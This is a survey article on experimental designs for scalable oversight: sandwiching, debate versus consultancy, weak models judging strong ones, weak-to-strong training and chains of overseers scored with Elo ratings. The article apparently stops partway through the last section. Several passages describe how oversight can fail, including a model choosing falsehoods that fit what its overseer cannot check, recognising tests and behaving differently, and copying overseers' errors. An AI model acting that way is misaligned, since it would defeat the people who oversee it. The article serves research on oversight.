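# Experimental designs for making research on AI oversight apply to superhuman systems

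## Sandwiching experiments and seven ways they differ from overseeing superhuman AI

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person picks the better of two answers from the model, and training then moves the model toward the kind of answer that people pick. This depends on the person being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is research on what to do when the person can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In this literature, an overseer is the person or model that judges, labels or rewards another system's work. An oversight procedure is the full set of steps by which the overseer reaches a judgement,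 including any help from AI.

Nobody can test an oversight procedure for superhuman AI directly. Suppose a system designs drugs better than any chemist, and a panel of chemists approves one of its designs. To find out whether the panel judged well, an experimenter needs someone who knows more about the design than the panel does, and the only candidate is the system being judged. According to juan v, who worked on the problem in a training programme for alignment researchers, studying oversight on the tasks that matter is infeasible by definition, because nobody would know whether the system had met its goals. The experimenter could wait to see whether the drug harms patients, but oversight is meant to catch mistakes before they reach the world. Commercial use doesn't supply the missing evidence either, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports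 no documented case of a frontier AI lab (a developer of the most capable models) using such oversight procedures in production.

Researchers experiment on AI systems they can still check and hope that the results carry over to superhuman ones. Social scientists use the term external validity for the degree to which an experiment's result holds in the situation the experiment stands for. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, uses the example of laboratory experiments in economics and psychology. Many of these are run on college students, and even a flawless study of students may not show how the general public would behave. According to the guide, carrying a result over is never mechanical. Researchers need a theory of which factors matter so that they can ask whether those factors differ between the experiment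 and the target. Nobody has yet overseen a superhuman system, so oversight researchers have to rely mostly on a list of the factors that differ.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the standard experimental design in 2021. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, finds an earlier version of the idea in 2019 work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. Cotra observed that the language model GPT-3 had absorbed an enormous amount of medical text, probably enough to give better health advice than a stranger on a forum, but by default it wrote like that stranger. She asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which can't be scored with a formula, so she passed over the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose wins and losses already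 supply a precise training signal.

Her design places the model between two groups of people, one worse than the model at the task and one better. The weaker group tries to train the model as well as the stronger group could have, without the stronger group's help. The stronger group then checks the result. For example, people who speak only one of two languages might try to produce a translation model as good as one trained by bilingual speakers. A sandwiching experiment is one in which the model is more capable than its overseer and less capable than the expert who scores the outcome.

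Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles.

- The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill, so that without assistance they can neither do the task reliably nor check the model's work on it. They may use any technique they like with the model. They may not use anything from the experts, and that includes things the experts wrote before the experiment began.
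- The model has most or all of the skill the task needs but doesn't reliably apply it.
- The experts can judge the work and make an honest effort to do so. They come in only at the end of each cycle, to score how well the non-experts did.

The protocol relies on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues define both in terms of a model's performance. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a moderate amount of further training on good examples, would make it perform well. It is misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when someone simply asks. In Cotra's medical example, the model has the knowledge, but simply asking doesn't elicit it.

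Work on a sandwiching problem runs in two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model, look at the results, and try again until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then compare the result with a model they have aligned themselves under careful supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a more recent study built on the protocol, rates an oversight technique by how small it makes the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. In the outer loop, researchers change the technique and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

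Researchers want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without correction from the outer loop, because a team overseeing a superhuman system would have only the inner loop. At some point the team would become convinced that the system was behaving well, and no expert would then check whether the team was right.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways to get a first experiment running. First, they kept the model static. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, so the experiment measured how well a person and a model answered questions together, not whether the person could improve the model. Bowman and colleagues regard success under this restriction as nearly as informative as success in the full protocol, since anyone who can reliably get good answers from a model can later train on those answers. Second,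 they replaced experts with labels, scoring participants on multiple-choice questions with known answers. This saves the cost of hiring specialists, but it removes the comparison with a model that specialists have supervised, which makes it harder to tell how good the best achievable result would have been.

### The 2022 experiment

The experiment used two existing sets of questions. MMLU's multiple-choice questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about stories and articles of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any educated reader of English can answer them given enough time, so Bowman and colleagues limited participants to five minutes per question. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

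The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and a separate 100 without it. They worked in a chat window with a reset button that cleared the model's memory of the conversation, and they stated their confidence with each answer. The interface then showed them the correct answer. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from sandwiching proper, because a real overseer gets no such feedback and has to work out unaided when a method is reliable enough to use. They gave the feedback so that participants would explore different strategies. It doesn't seem to have taught participants much about the questions themselves, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

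The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The "vote" rows combine the participants' answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. For the stronger of the two model-only rows, the model wrote 20 separate chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the one that a second, preference-scoring model rated highest.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
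| Unaided participants, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided participants, vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A participant with the model beat the best model-only result by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat an unaided participant by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Voting widened the QuALITY gain to 36 points. The samples are small, and on 100 questions chance alone moves a score of 78% by about four points in either direction. The assisted vote's 12-point lead over the model on MMLU is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The expert scores are also imperfect points of comparison, because the MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee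 of specialists would score and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit. If we accept those scores, the model's help closed half the gap between the unaided vote and the experts on MMLU (12 points of 24) and most of it on QuALITY (36 of 43.5).

Participants got these gains by working around the model's weaknesses. They came to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, several turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation from the story and searched the text to check that it was there.

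These habits were not enough to make participants' judgements reliable. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and it was right on 81% of those. In one transcript, a participant asked about the amount of work each leadership style produced in a 1939 experiment, resetting the conversation between questions as the careful participants did. The model correctly denied that laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, but added that the democratic group had been the most productive. After another reset, it wrongly denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most, and said that a "participative" style had outperformed both the authoritarian and the democratic ones. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".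 Both replies placed authoritarian leadership behind another style, so asking again after a reset did not bring out the right answer.

Bowman and colleagues left two of their ten participants out of the results table, because sandwiching needs an overseer who lacks something the model has. In each group of five, one participant scored far above the others without any help, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both outscored the model's best result on its own. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from other contact with the pair they judged them to be unusually good at trivia and at speed-reading. They concede that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases in which the model's help does no good. It also shows how easily a sandwiching experiment can fail to produce the gap it needs. The researchers had picked the tasks to create that gap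 and had put a time limit on one of them, but two of the ten participants still outscored the model.

How far the gains extend beyond question answering is uncertain. *Confirmation bias* contrasts the 2022 result with wider research on people working with AI, in which the benefit depends heavily on the task. Bowman and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which simple explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much and worsened their joint performance.

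### Debate and consultancy

The 2022 participants chatted with the model as they saw fit, which Bowman and colleagues treated as a trivial baseline. Most later experiments give the overseer a more structured procedure, often debate or consultancy. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models (or two copies of one model) argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case, and an overseer who cannot answer the question alone decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the overseer only has to follow the exchange. The full version trains the debaters to win, but many experiments only instruct a model to take a side. In consultancy, the overseer hears and can question a single model, which argues for an answer the experimenter assigned, possibly the wrong one. Researchers often run both procedures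 on the same questions, and the difference in the overseers' accuracy indicates how much the opponent contributes. Bowman and colleagues noted that debate also suits sandwiching because a model assigned the wrong side has to produce the most persuasive misleading case it can, even if it is ordinarily helpful, which makes the test harder for the overseer.

### Seven differences

Cotra gave a reason to expect sandwiching results to carry over to superhuman models. If a technique lets weaker overseers match stronger ones in several fields and at several levels of overseer ability, without drawing on the experts' knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to stop working just as models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This argument covers only a small step past the experts, on tasks and with models like those in the experiments. Overseeing a superhuman system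 differs from a sandwiching experiment in seven ways.

1. An answer key exists. An answer key is whatever tells the experimenter the right answer: an expert, a dataset label, a game result, a proof checker or a stronger model. Bowman and colleagues could count their participants' mistakes because MMLU and QuALITY come with labels, and an overseer of superhuman AI would have nothing to count against.

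2. The gap is one of knowledge or time, which teaching could close. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. In 2022 it consisted of facts that participants had never learned and pages they had no time to read, so a textbook or half an hour with the story would have removed much of it; a superhuman system might reason in ways that no amount of teaching would let a person follow.

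3. The gap is small and lies within the human range. The best model-only result beat the average unaided participant by 8 points on MMLU and 18 on QuALITY, and two people out of ten beat the model. A superhuman system would be ahead of every possible overseer, perhaps by a long way.

4. The model is not trying to mislead. The 2022 assistant had been through training to be helpful, and its false statements were ordinary mistakes. A system with aims of its own could choose its false statements to fit whatever the overseer fails to check.

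5. Errors shared by the overseer and the answer key go unseen. If both hold the same false belief, the experiment records a correct judgement. The risk grows when models fill both places, since, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues, shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people.

6. The tasks are those on which researchers developed the procedure. They adjust the instructions and the interface until the procedure works on a dataset, and then report how well it works on that dataset. Bowman and colleagues piloted their set-up at length and took their questions from the portions of MMLU and QuALITY that researchers set aside for development, whereas the overseers of a superhuman system would meet kinds of task on which nobody had practised.

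7. The model may recognise the test. A capable model can sometimes tell from the wording or the format of a task that researchers are examining it, and it may then behave differently than it would in real use. The experiment would in that case measure only how the model behaves under examination.

The design also needs experts who outperform the model, and fewer people qualify as models improve. In 2022, the estimated MMLU score for a committee of experts was 24 points above the model's best score alone. In the following years, researchers were working on tasks for which no such expert exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert's ability, and estimates a system's accuracy largely from weaker judgements in which a specialist rules out one wrong option without knowing the right one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than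 You Think* considers future AI systems that do alignment research, and warns that their solutions may rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. If so, no human could take the expert's role in a sandwiching experiment on those tasks.

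## Replacing the people with models

A sandwiching experiment with human participants usually takes weeks to set up, because researchers often need many attempts to work out how people can use a model on a task they can't do themselves. Each participant may then spend tens of minutes on one question, and the researchers need enough questions to measure an average. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment, asked that year whether a deliberately weakened language model could replace the non-expert, an idea he called artificial sandwiching. A plainer name is the model-only sandwich, since models replace the non-expert and, in some versions, the expert.

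1. The experimenter chooses a weak overseer. This can be a smaller model, a model that doesn't get to see the text a question is about, or a model with a short context (a low limit on how much text it can take in at once). It has to be too weak to do the task alone but good enough to make a real attempt at the overseer's job.
2. The experimenter chooses a stronger model and instructs it how to behave, for example to argue for an assigned answer that may be wrong.
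3. The two models go through the oversight procedure, and the overseer gives a judgement.
4. The experimenter scores the judgements against an answer key. Most studies use the labels that come with a dataset, but a still stronger model can also supply the answers.

Bowman estimated that once a basic setup works, researchers can try a new variant in a few hours. The design also slightly widens the choice of tasks, because a task has to be too hard for the weakened model but doesn't have to be too hard for a person.

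### Deferring to the stronger model

Bowman himself worried about this design because two sizes of one assistant differ in ability but may not have different goals in any interesting sense. If they don't, the weak overseer's best strategy is to ask the stronger model for the answer and accept it without checking. Debate avoids this because the experimenter instructs one of the models to argue for a wrong answer. But that solution only works for procedures built around opposed models, and Bowman left open how else to put the two models at odds.

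Charlie Steiner replied that the design leaves out the part of sandwiching that interested him. Someone who wants a particular essay has to convey what they want to the model, even if the model writes better than they do. A small model that picks the right option after a debate conveys no such information, because the question already determines what counts as success. Steiner suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and letting it try to steer the large model until the large model acted on that goal.

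Bowman answered Steiner only in passing, in an exchange with another researcher, Jérémy Scheurer. Scheurer had proposed a chess version, in which a weak player learns by consulting a strong one that sometimes gives bad advice. Bowman wasn't sure that learning from unreliable advice was a problem specific to alignment. He said that, like Steiner, he mainly wanted a quick way to pilot techniques that researchers could later adapt to people, but he didn't supply the test that Steiner found missing.

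### Weak models judging strong ones

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) applied the design to nine sets of two-option questions, drawing 128 questions from each set and making about five million model calls. Google DeepMind's Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the overseer was Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, or Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

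Three kinds of task created different gaps between the overseer and the arguing models.

- In the three extractive tasks, the arguing models had an article that the overseer couldn't see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine.
- In the five closed tasks, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles and difficult science questions, everyone saw the same material, so the gap was one of skill.
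- The multimodal task used university-level questions with images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read these, so it oversaw copies of itself.

Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues give this result little weight, because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and the overseer heard no opposing argument. They consider the overseer answering alone a harder baseline to beat. How debate compared with that baseline depended on the task and the size of the gap.

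| Overseer | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if debate had no effect. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to get anything from the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the models it was judging. The informative cases on the closed tasks are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and their results suggest a small benefit or none. On the extractive tasks, every overseer did best when Kenton and colleagues gave it the article. Debate seems to have helped there mostly by showing the overseer parts of the text that the experimenters had hidden.

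Adding rounds of argument, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts, and showing the overseer worked examples made little difference. Asking the overseer to reason in writing before answering made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar work for models whose training mostly rewards answering questions directly. If so, some of the weak results come from using models as overseers and might not appear with people.

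They also ran versions in which the stronger model picked its own side, which brings back Bowman's worry. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones, so an overseer that always agreed with it would have scored the same. Overseers accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued the other side, overseers did slightly worse on the questions where the first model had chosen correctly and much better where it hadn't. This is better evidence for debate than its win over a consultant with an assigned side, because the purpose of oversight is to catch the stronger model's mistakes.

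*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of model judges, paired two judge models for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters worked with a much stronger partner, final decisions were 29 to 32 percentage points more accurate than first-round ones. Pairs from one family, or pairs of top models, gained 0.5 to 5 points. The larger gain is hard to interpret because the small model may have learned something from its partner's arguments or just adopted its partner's verdicts. Some of the gain may also have come from repairing unreadable answers, since the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round reply. It didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much this contributed. The audit presents the pattern as only suggestive.

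### Scoring the procedure instead of the overseer

An overseer's accuracy is a poor measure of an oversight procedure if the overseer can score well by deferring. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the stronger model picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would look excellent with a weak overseer and a mostly truthful model, even though it involves no oversight.

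They propose to measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs the procedure twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. The measure, called the agent score difference, is

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the overseer gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical models that write their arguments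 at the same time, because the overseer reads the same transcript in both runs. In that case the measure gives the same information as accuracy.

Their demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the overseer. The arguing models were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, a squared-error measure that stays finite when a probability is zero. With their formula, the result works out to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can range from −2 to 2.

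| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Overseer answers alone | 1.24 |
| Overseer reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The overseer did far worse with consultancy than with no help. It gave wrong answers almost as much credence as right ones, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that letting it converse with the consultant made it easier to manipulate. Debate improved on answering alone, but by a much smaller margin. In the two versions with simultaneous arguments, the overseer put about four percentage points more probability on the right answer, which is a small difference for a test of 100 questions.

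The measure can also provide evidence about models stronger than those in the experiment. For each procedure, the researchers checked whether the advantage of telling the truth grew as the arguing models became more persuasive. It grew in all four versions of debate. Consultancy showed no consistent trend, with slopes from −7.2 to 6.8 depending on the version. The researchers call the debate trend encouraging but not a guarantee for superhuman models. The method also assumes that current models can argue convincingly for falsehoods when prompted to, and a model that had learned to mislead in training might do it differently. They recommend that later work report the worst score as well as the average, since a single rare failure could be catastrophic.

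### Weak-to-strong training

In debate and consultancy, the stronger model's arguments help the overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the overseer, a weaker model, no help. They trained a stronger model on the overseer's flawed labels, a method called weak-to-strong training, and looked at what the stronger model learned.

The experiment compares three models on the same test questions. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels to make the weak supervisor, then had it label a fresh set of examples. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to show what it could do with perfect supervision. That last score is the ceiling, and it does the job that the expert does in a sandwich. The result is

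performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A ratio of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a ratio of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The ratio should be read alongside the raw scores, because a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling of 62% also give 0.5.

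The models were all from the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. The results varied widely by task.

- On 22 standard language-classification datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, the recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.
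- On predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels, raised the recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap, but it didn't help everywhere. On chess, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped, and others have developed this idea into chains of overseers.

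Weak-to-strong training comes closer than debate to what Steiner asked for, because the stronger model has to learn the overseer's wishes from the labels. Recovery was poorest on the ChatGPT task, which is the task most about wishes because its correct labels are people's preferences. That is one task from 2023, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from the language datasets.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their set-up may be easier than the real problem. First, the strong models were trained on human writing that covers many of the test tasks, so the training labels only had to bring out knowledge the models probably already had. A superhuman model might have abilities that no text describes. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer image models that had been pretrained without classification labels, and the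 newer models still performed much better than AlexNet. Second, the strong models had not been trained to predict what a weaker model would say, whereas a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, and might learn to reproduce its overseers' mistakes.

### A stronger model as the answer key

All the experiments so far score answers against dataset labels. An experimenter who runs out of labelled tasks can ask a still stronger model for the right answers, but the score then measures agreement with that model, and agreement goes up whenever the two models make the same mistakes.

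Suppose the student is right on 300 of 400 yes/no questions (75%) and the answer key is right on 380 (95%). When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they have given the same answer, so the experiment counts the student's answer as correct.

- If their errors are independent, both are right on 285 questions and both are wrong on 5. They agree on 290, and the experiment reports 72.5%.
- If every error of the key is also an error of the student, both are right on 300 questions and both are wrong on 20. They agree on 320, and the experiment reports 80%.
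- If they never err on the same question, they agree on 280, and the experiment reports 70%.

So a student whose true score is 75% can score anywhere from 70% to 80% against the key. If the experimenter knew that the errors were independent, they could recover the true score by subtracting the key's 5% error rate from the agreement and dividing by 0.9, which turns 72.5% back into 75%. If the errors are fully shared, the same correction turns 80% into 83%.

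Shared errors can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another student is right on 320 questions (80%) and its errors are independent of the key's. It agrees with the key on 308 questions, so its measured accuracy is 77%. The student that is right on 75% and shares all the key's errors has a measured accuracy of 80%, so the worse student scores higher. An experimenter choosing between two oversight procedures this way could pick the one that makes the student's mistakes more like the key's.

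Burns and colleagues measured how often student models agreed with the weak supervisors that had trained them. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which on yes/no questions can only happen if more than half of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's. The student had learned from the supervisor's labels, so this is an unfavourable case, and larger students copied fewer of the errors. Still, an answer key that shares the student's training data could have some of the same problem.

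Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini overseers rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that models prefer text from their own family. Using an answer key from a different developer may therefore reduce the overlap, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

### Model overseers compared with people

Sandwiching experiments without people are informative about human oversight only if the weak models judge roughly as people do. Researchers can test this by having both judge the same material.

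*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 and 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, or after consultancy with one copy. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. With GPT-4o as the overseer, accuracy with debate was 69.8%, almost the same as for people. Every kind of overseer was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

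The average scores do not show how often the model and the people disagreed. After debate, GPT-4o and the human participants gave the same verdict on 67.9% of judgements. Two overseers with these scores would have agreed about 58% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated, and nearly always if they had erred on the same claims. These figures imply that the model was right on roughly half of the judgements that people got wrong. That may not matter much for comparing two procedures, but it matters a lot if researchers want to know which falsehoods would get past a person.

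Rahman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o more like their participants by instructing it to take on their age, education, politics and views about the disease. With debate, these personas scored 78.5%, well above the participants, and agreed with them no more often (66.1%). Taking on a person's traits evidently didn't make the model err like that person.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found that debate helped people but mostly didn't help models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The 507 human participants were spread over five conditions. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it. The improvement is statistically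 significant, but with about a hundred people per condition, 57.6% isn't clearly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

The models began with far more knowledge. The figures below are percentages of correct answers from overseers with no special instructions.

| Overseer | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
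| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left debate little to add. If so, most of these models were never the weak overseers the design needs. To create a gap, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then started near 50% overall, and debate moved the model towards its assigned belief, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did improve significantly. Carro and colleagues admit that these instructions are a poor substitute for a real misconception, since they told the models both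 to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

They also suggest, consistent with Kenton and colleagues' results, that debate may work best when the ability gap between debaters and overseer is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and the small open models too far below them to follow the arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only where the debaters were better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under either account, researchers would have to measure the gap before treating a null result as evidence against debate. People may also differ from models in ways unrelated to ability.

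Models may grade work differently from people even when they agree about which work is better. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared the scores that models and people gave the same debate speeches. When a model such as Qwen-72B replaced one human scorer, agreement was at least as high as it was among people. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people. A researcher who only needs a ranking could use such a model, but one who needs a pass mark would have to recalibrate it against people's scores.

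### Effects on the seven differences

Using models as overseers doesn't fully remove any of the seven differences between sandwiching and overseeing superhuman AI. It helps most with the size of the capability gap. Researchers can choose how wide to make the gap, as Burns and colleagues did, whereas Bowman and colleagues had to accept the gap between their model and the people they hired. But the gap stays within a range people can measure, because they can still check the stronger model.

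Using models as overseers can also make the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees more like one that teaching couldn't close. Gemma 7B wouldn't become Gemini Pro 1.5 by reading a textbook. Withholding an article from the overseer doesn't have this advantage, since Kenton and colleagues' overseers closed the gap as soon as they could read the article.

Every score above still depends on an answer key, and the stronger model still isn't trying to mislead on its own initiative. Prompts can make it argue for falsehoods, but Kenton and colleagues point out that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at doing so.

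Researchers still test procedures on the tasks they used to develop them. Fast experiments make this easier to do by accident, because a team can try dozens of variants on one dataset in a week. Speed also makes precautions easier to take. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

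Replacing the people with models does not make the model being tested any less likely to recognise the test, and sometimes makes it more likely. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for example, told their consultant outright in its instructions that it was part of an experiment on debate.

Replacing people with models worsens the problem of errors shared by the overseer and the answer key, and adding more copies of the same model as overseers doesn't solve it. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 overseers were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In panels of seven overseers drawn from five different models, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

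Because the overseer isn't human, the design also adds a difference that sandwiching with people doesn't have. Bowman kept experiments with people as the priority in his own work for a related reason. He expected most workable ways of aligning AI to need some input from real people, and researchers had little practice at collecting it.

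## Chains of overseers, each slightly weaker than the system it checks

Weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles worked best when supervisor and student were close in size, which suggests crossing a wide gap in several short steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger one passes, it checks the next, still stronger model. Burns and colleagues call the idea long-standing and cite essays on it from 2018 and 2019 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

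If developers reach a superhuman system through many small steps, a sandwiching experiment with a small gap is a reasonable model of one step, though it is a poor model of people overseeing the superhuman system directly. This gives the following design.

1. The experimenter lines up models from weakest to strongest, with a small gap between neighbours.
2. For each pair of neighbours, the experimenter runs a sandwich. The weaker model oversees the stronger one, and an answer key scores the result.
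3. The experimenter combines the success rates of the separate links into a prediction for the whole chain.
4. To say anything about links that no answer key can reach, the experimenter assumes that the pattern found lower down continues.

The design is only as good as the rule for combining the links and the assumption about the links above them.

### Elo ratings

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated failure rates for such chains, because other dangerous technologies have numerical limits. US regulators, for example, want reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. Most earlier arguments for nested oversight didn't include numbers.

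They treat oversight as a game between two players. The adversary is the more capable model and tries to get away with something, and the overseer tries to stop it. To measure skill at the game they use Elo ratings, which chess players know well. An Elo rating is a score from which anyone can compute the chance that one player beats another:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

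The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of games, one 200 points above wins 76%, and one 400 points above wins 91%, or ten wins for every loss. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9%. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess.

Ratings also give predictions for pairs that have never played each other. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance against C. This assumes that skill is a single quantity, so no player has a style that works unusually well against a particular opponent.

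Each model in the study has three ratings. One measures its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The other two measure its skill at a particular game as overseer and as adversary. To estimate these, the researchers had models play each other in both roles and found the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the results.

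They then asked how skill at a game depends on general ability, and proposed a line with three pieces:

- Below some minimum ability g₁, the game rating stays at a floor. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- Between g₁ and a higher point g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line. With a slope of 1, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.
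- Above g₂, the game rating stays at a ceiling. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however clever they are.

The first test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The programs' ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose as the models got stronger, and flattened again once the models had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern.

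### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games and 14 language models that were available in early 2025. Engels and colleagues fitted a simpler line where the data had no floor or ceiling.

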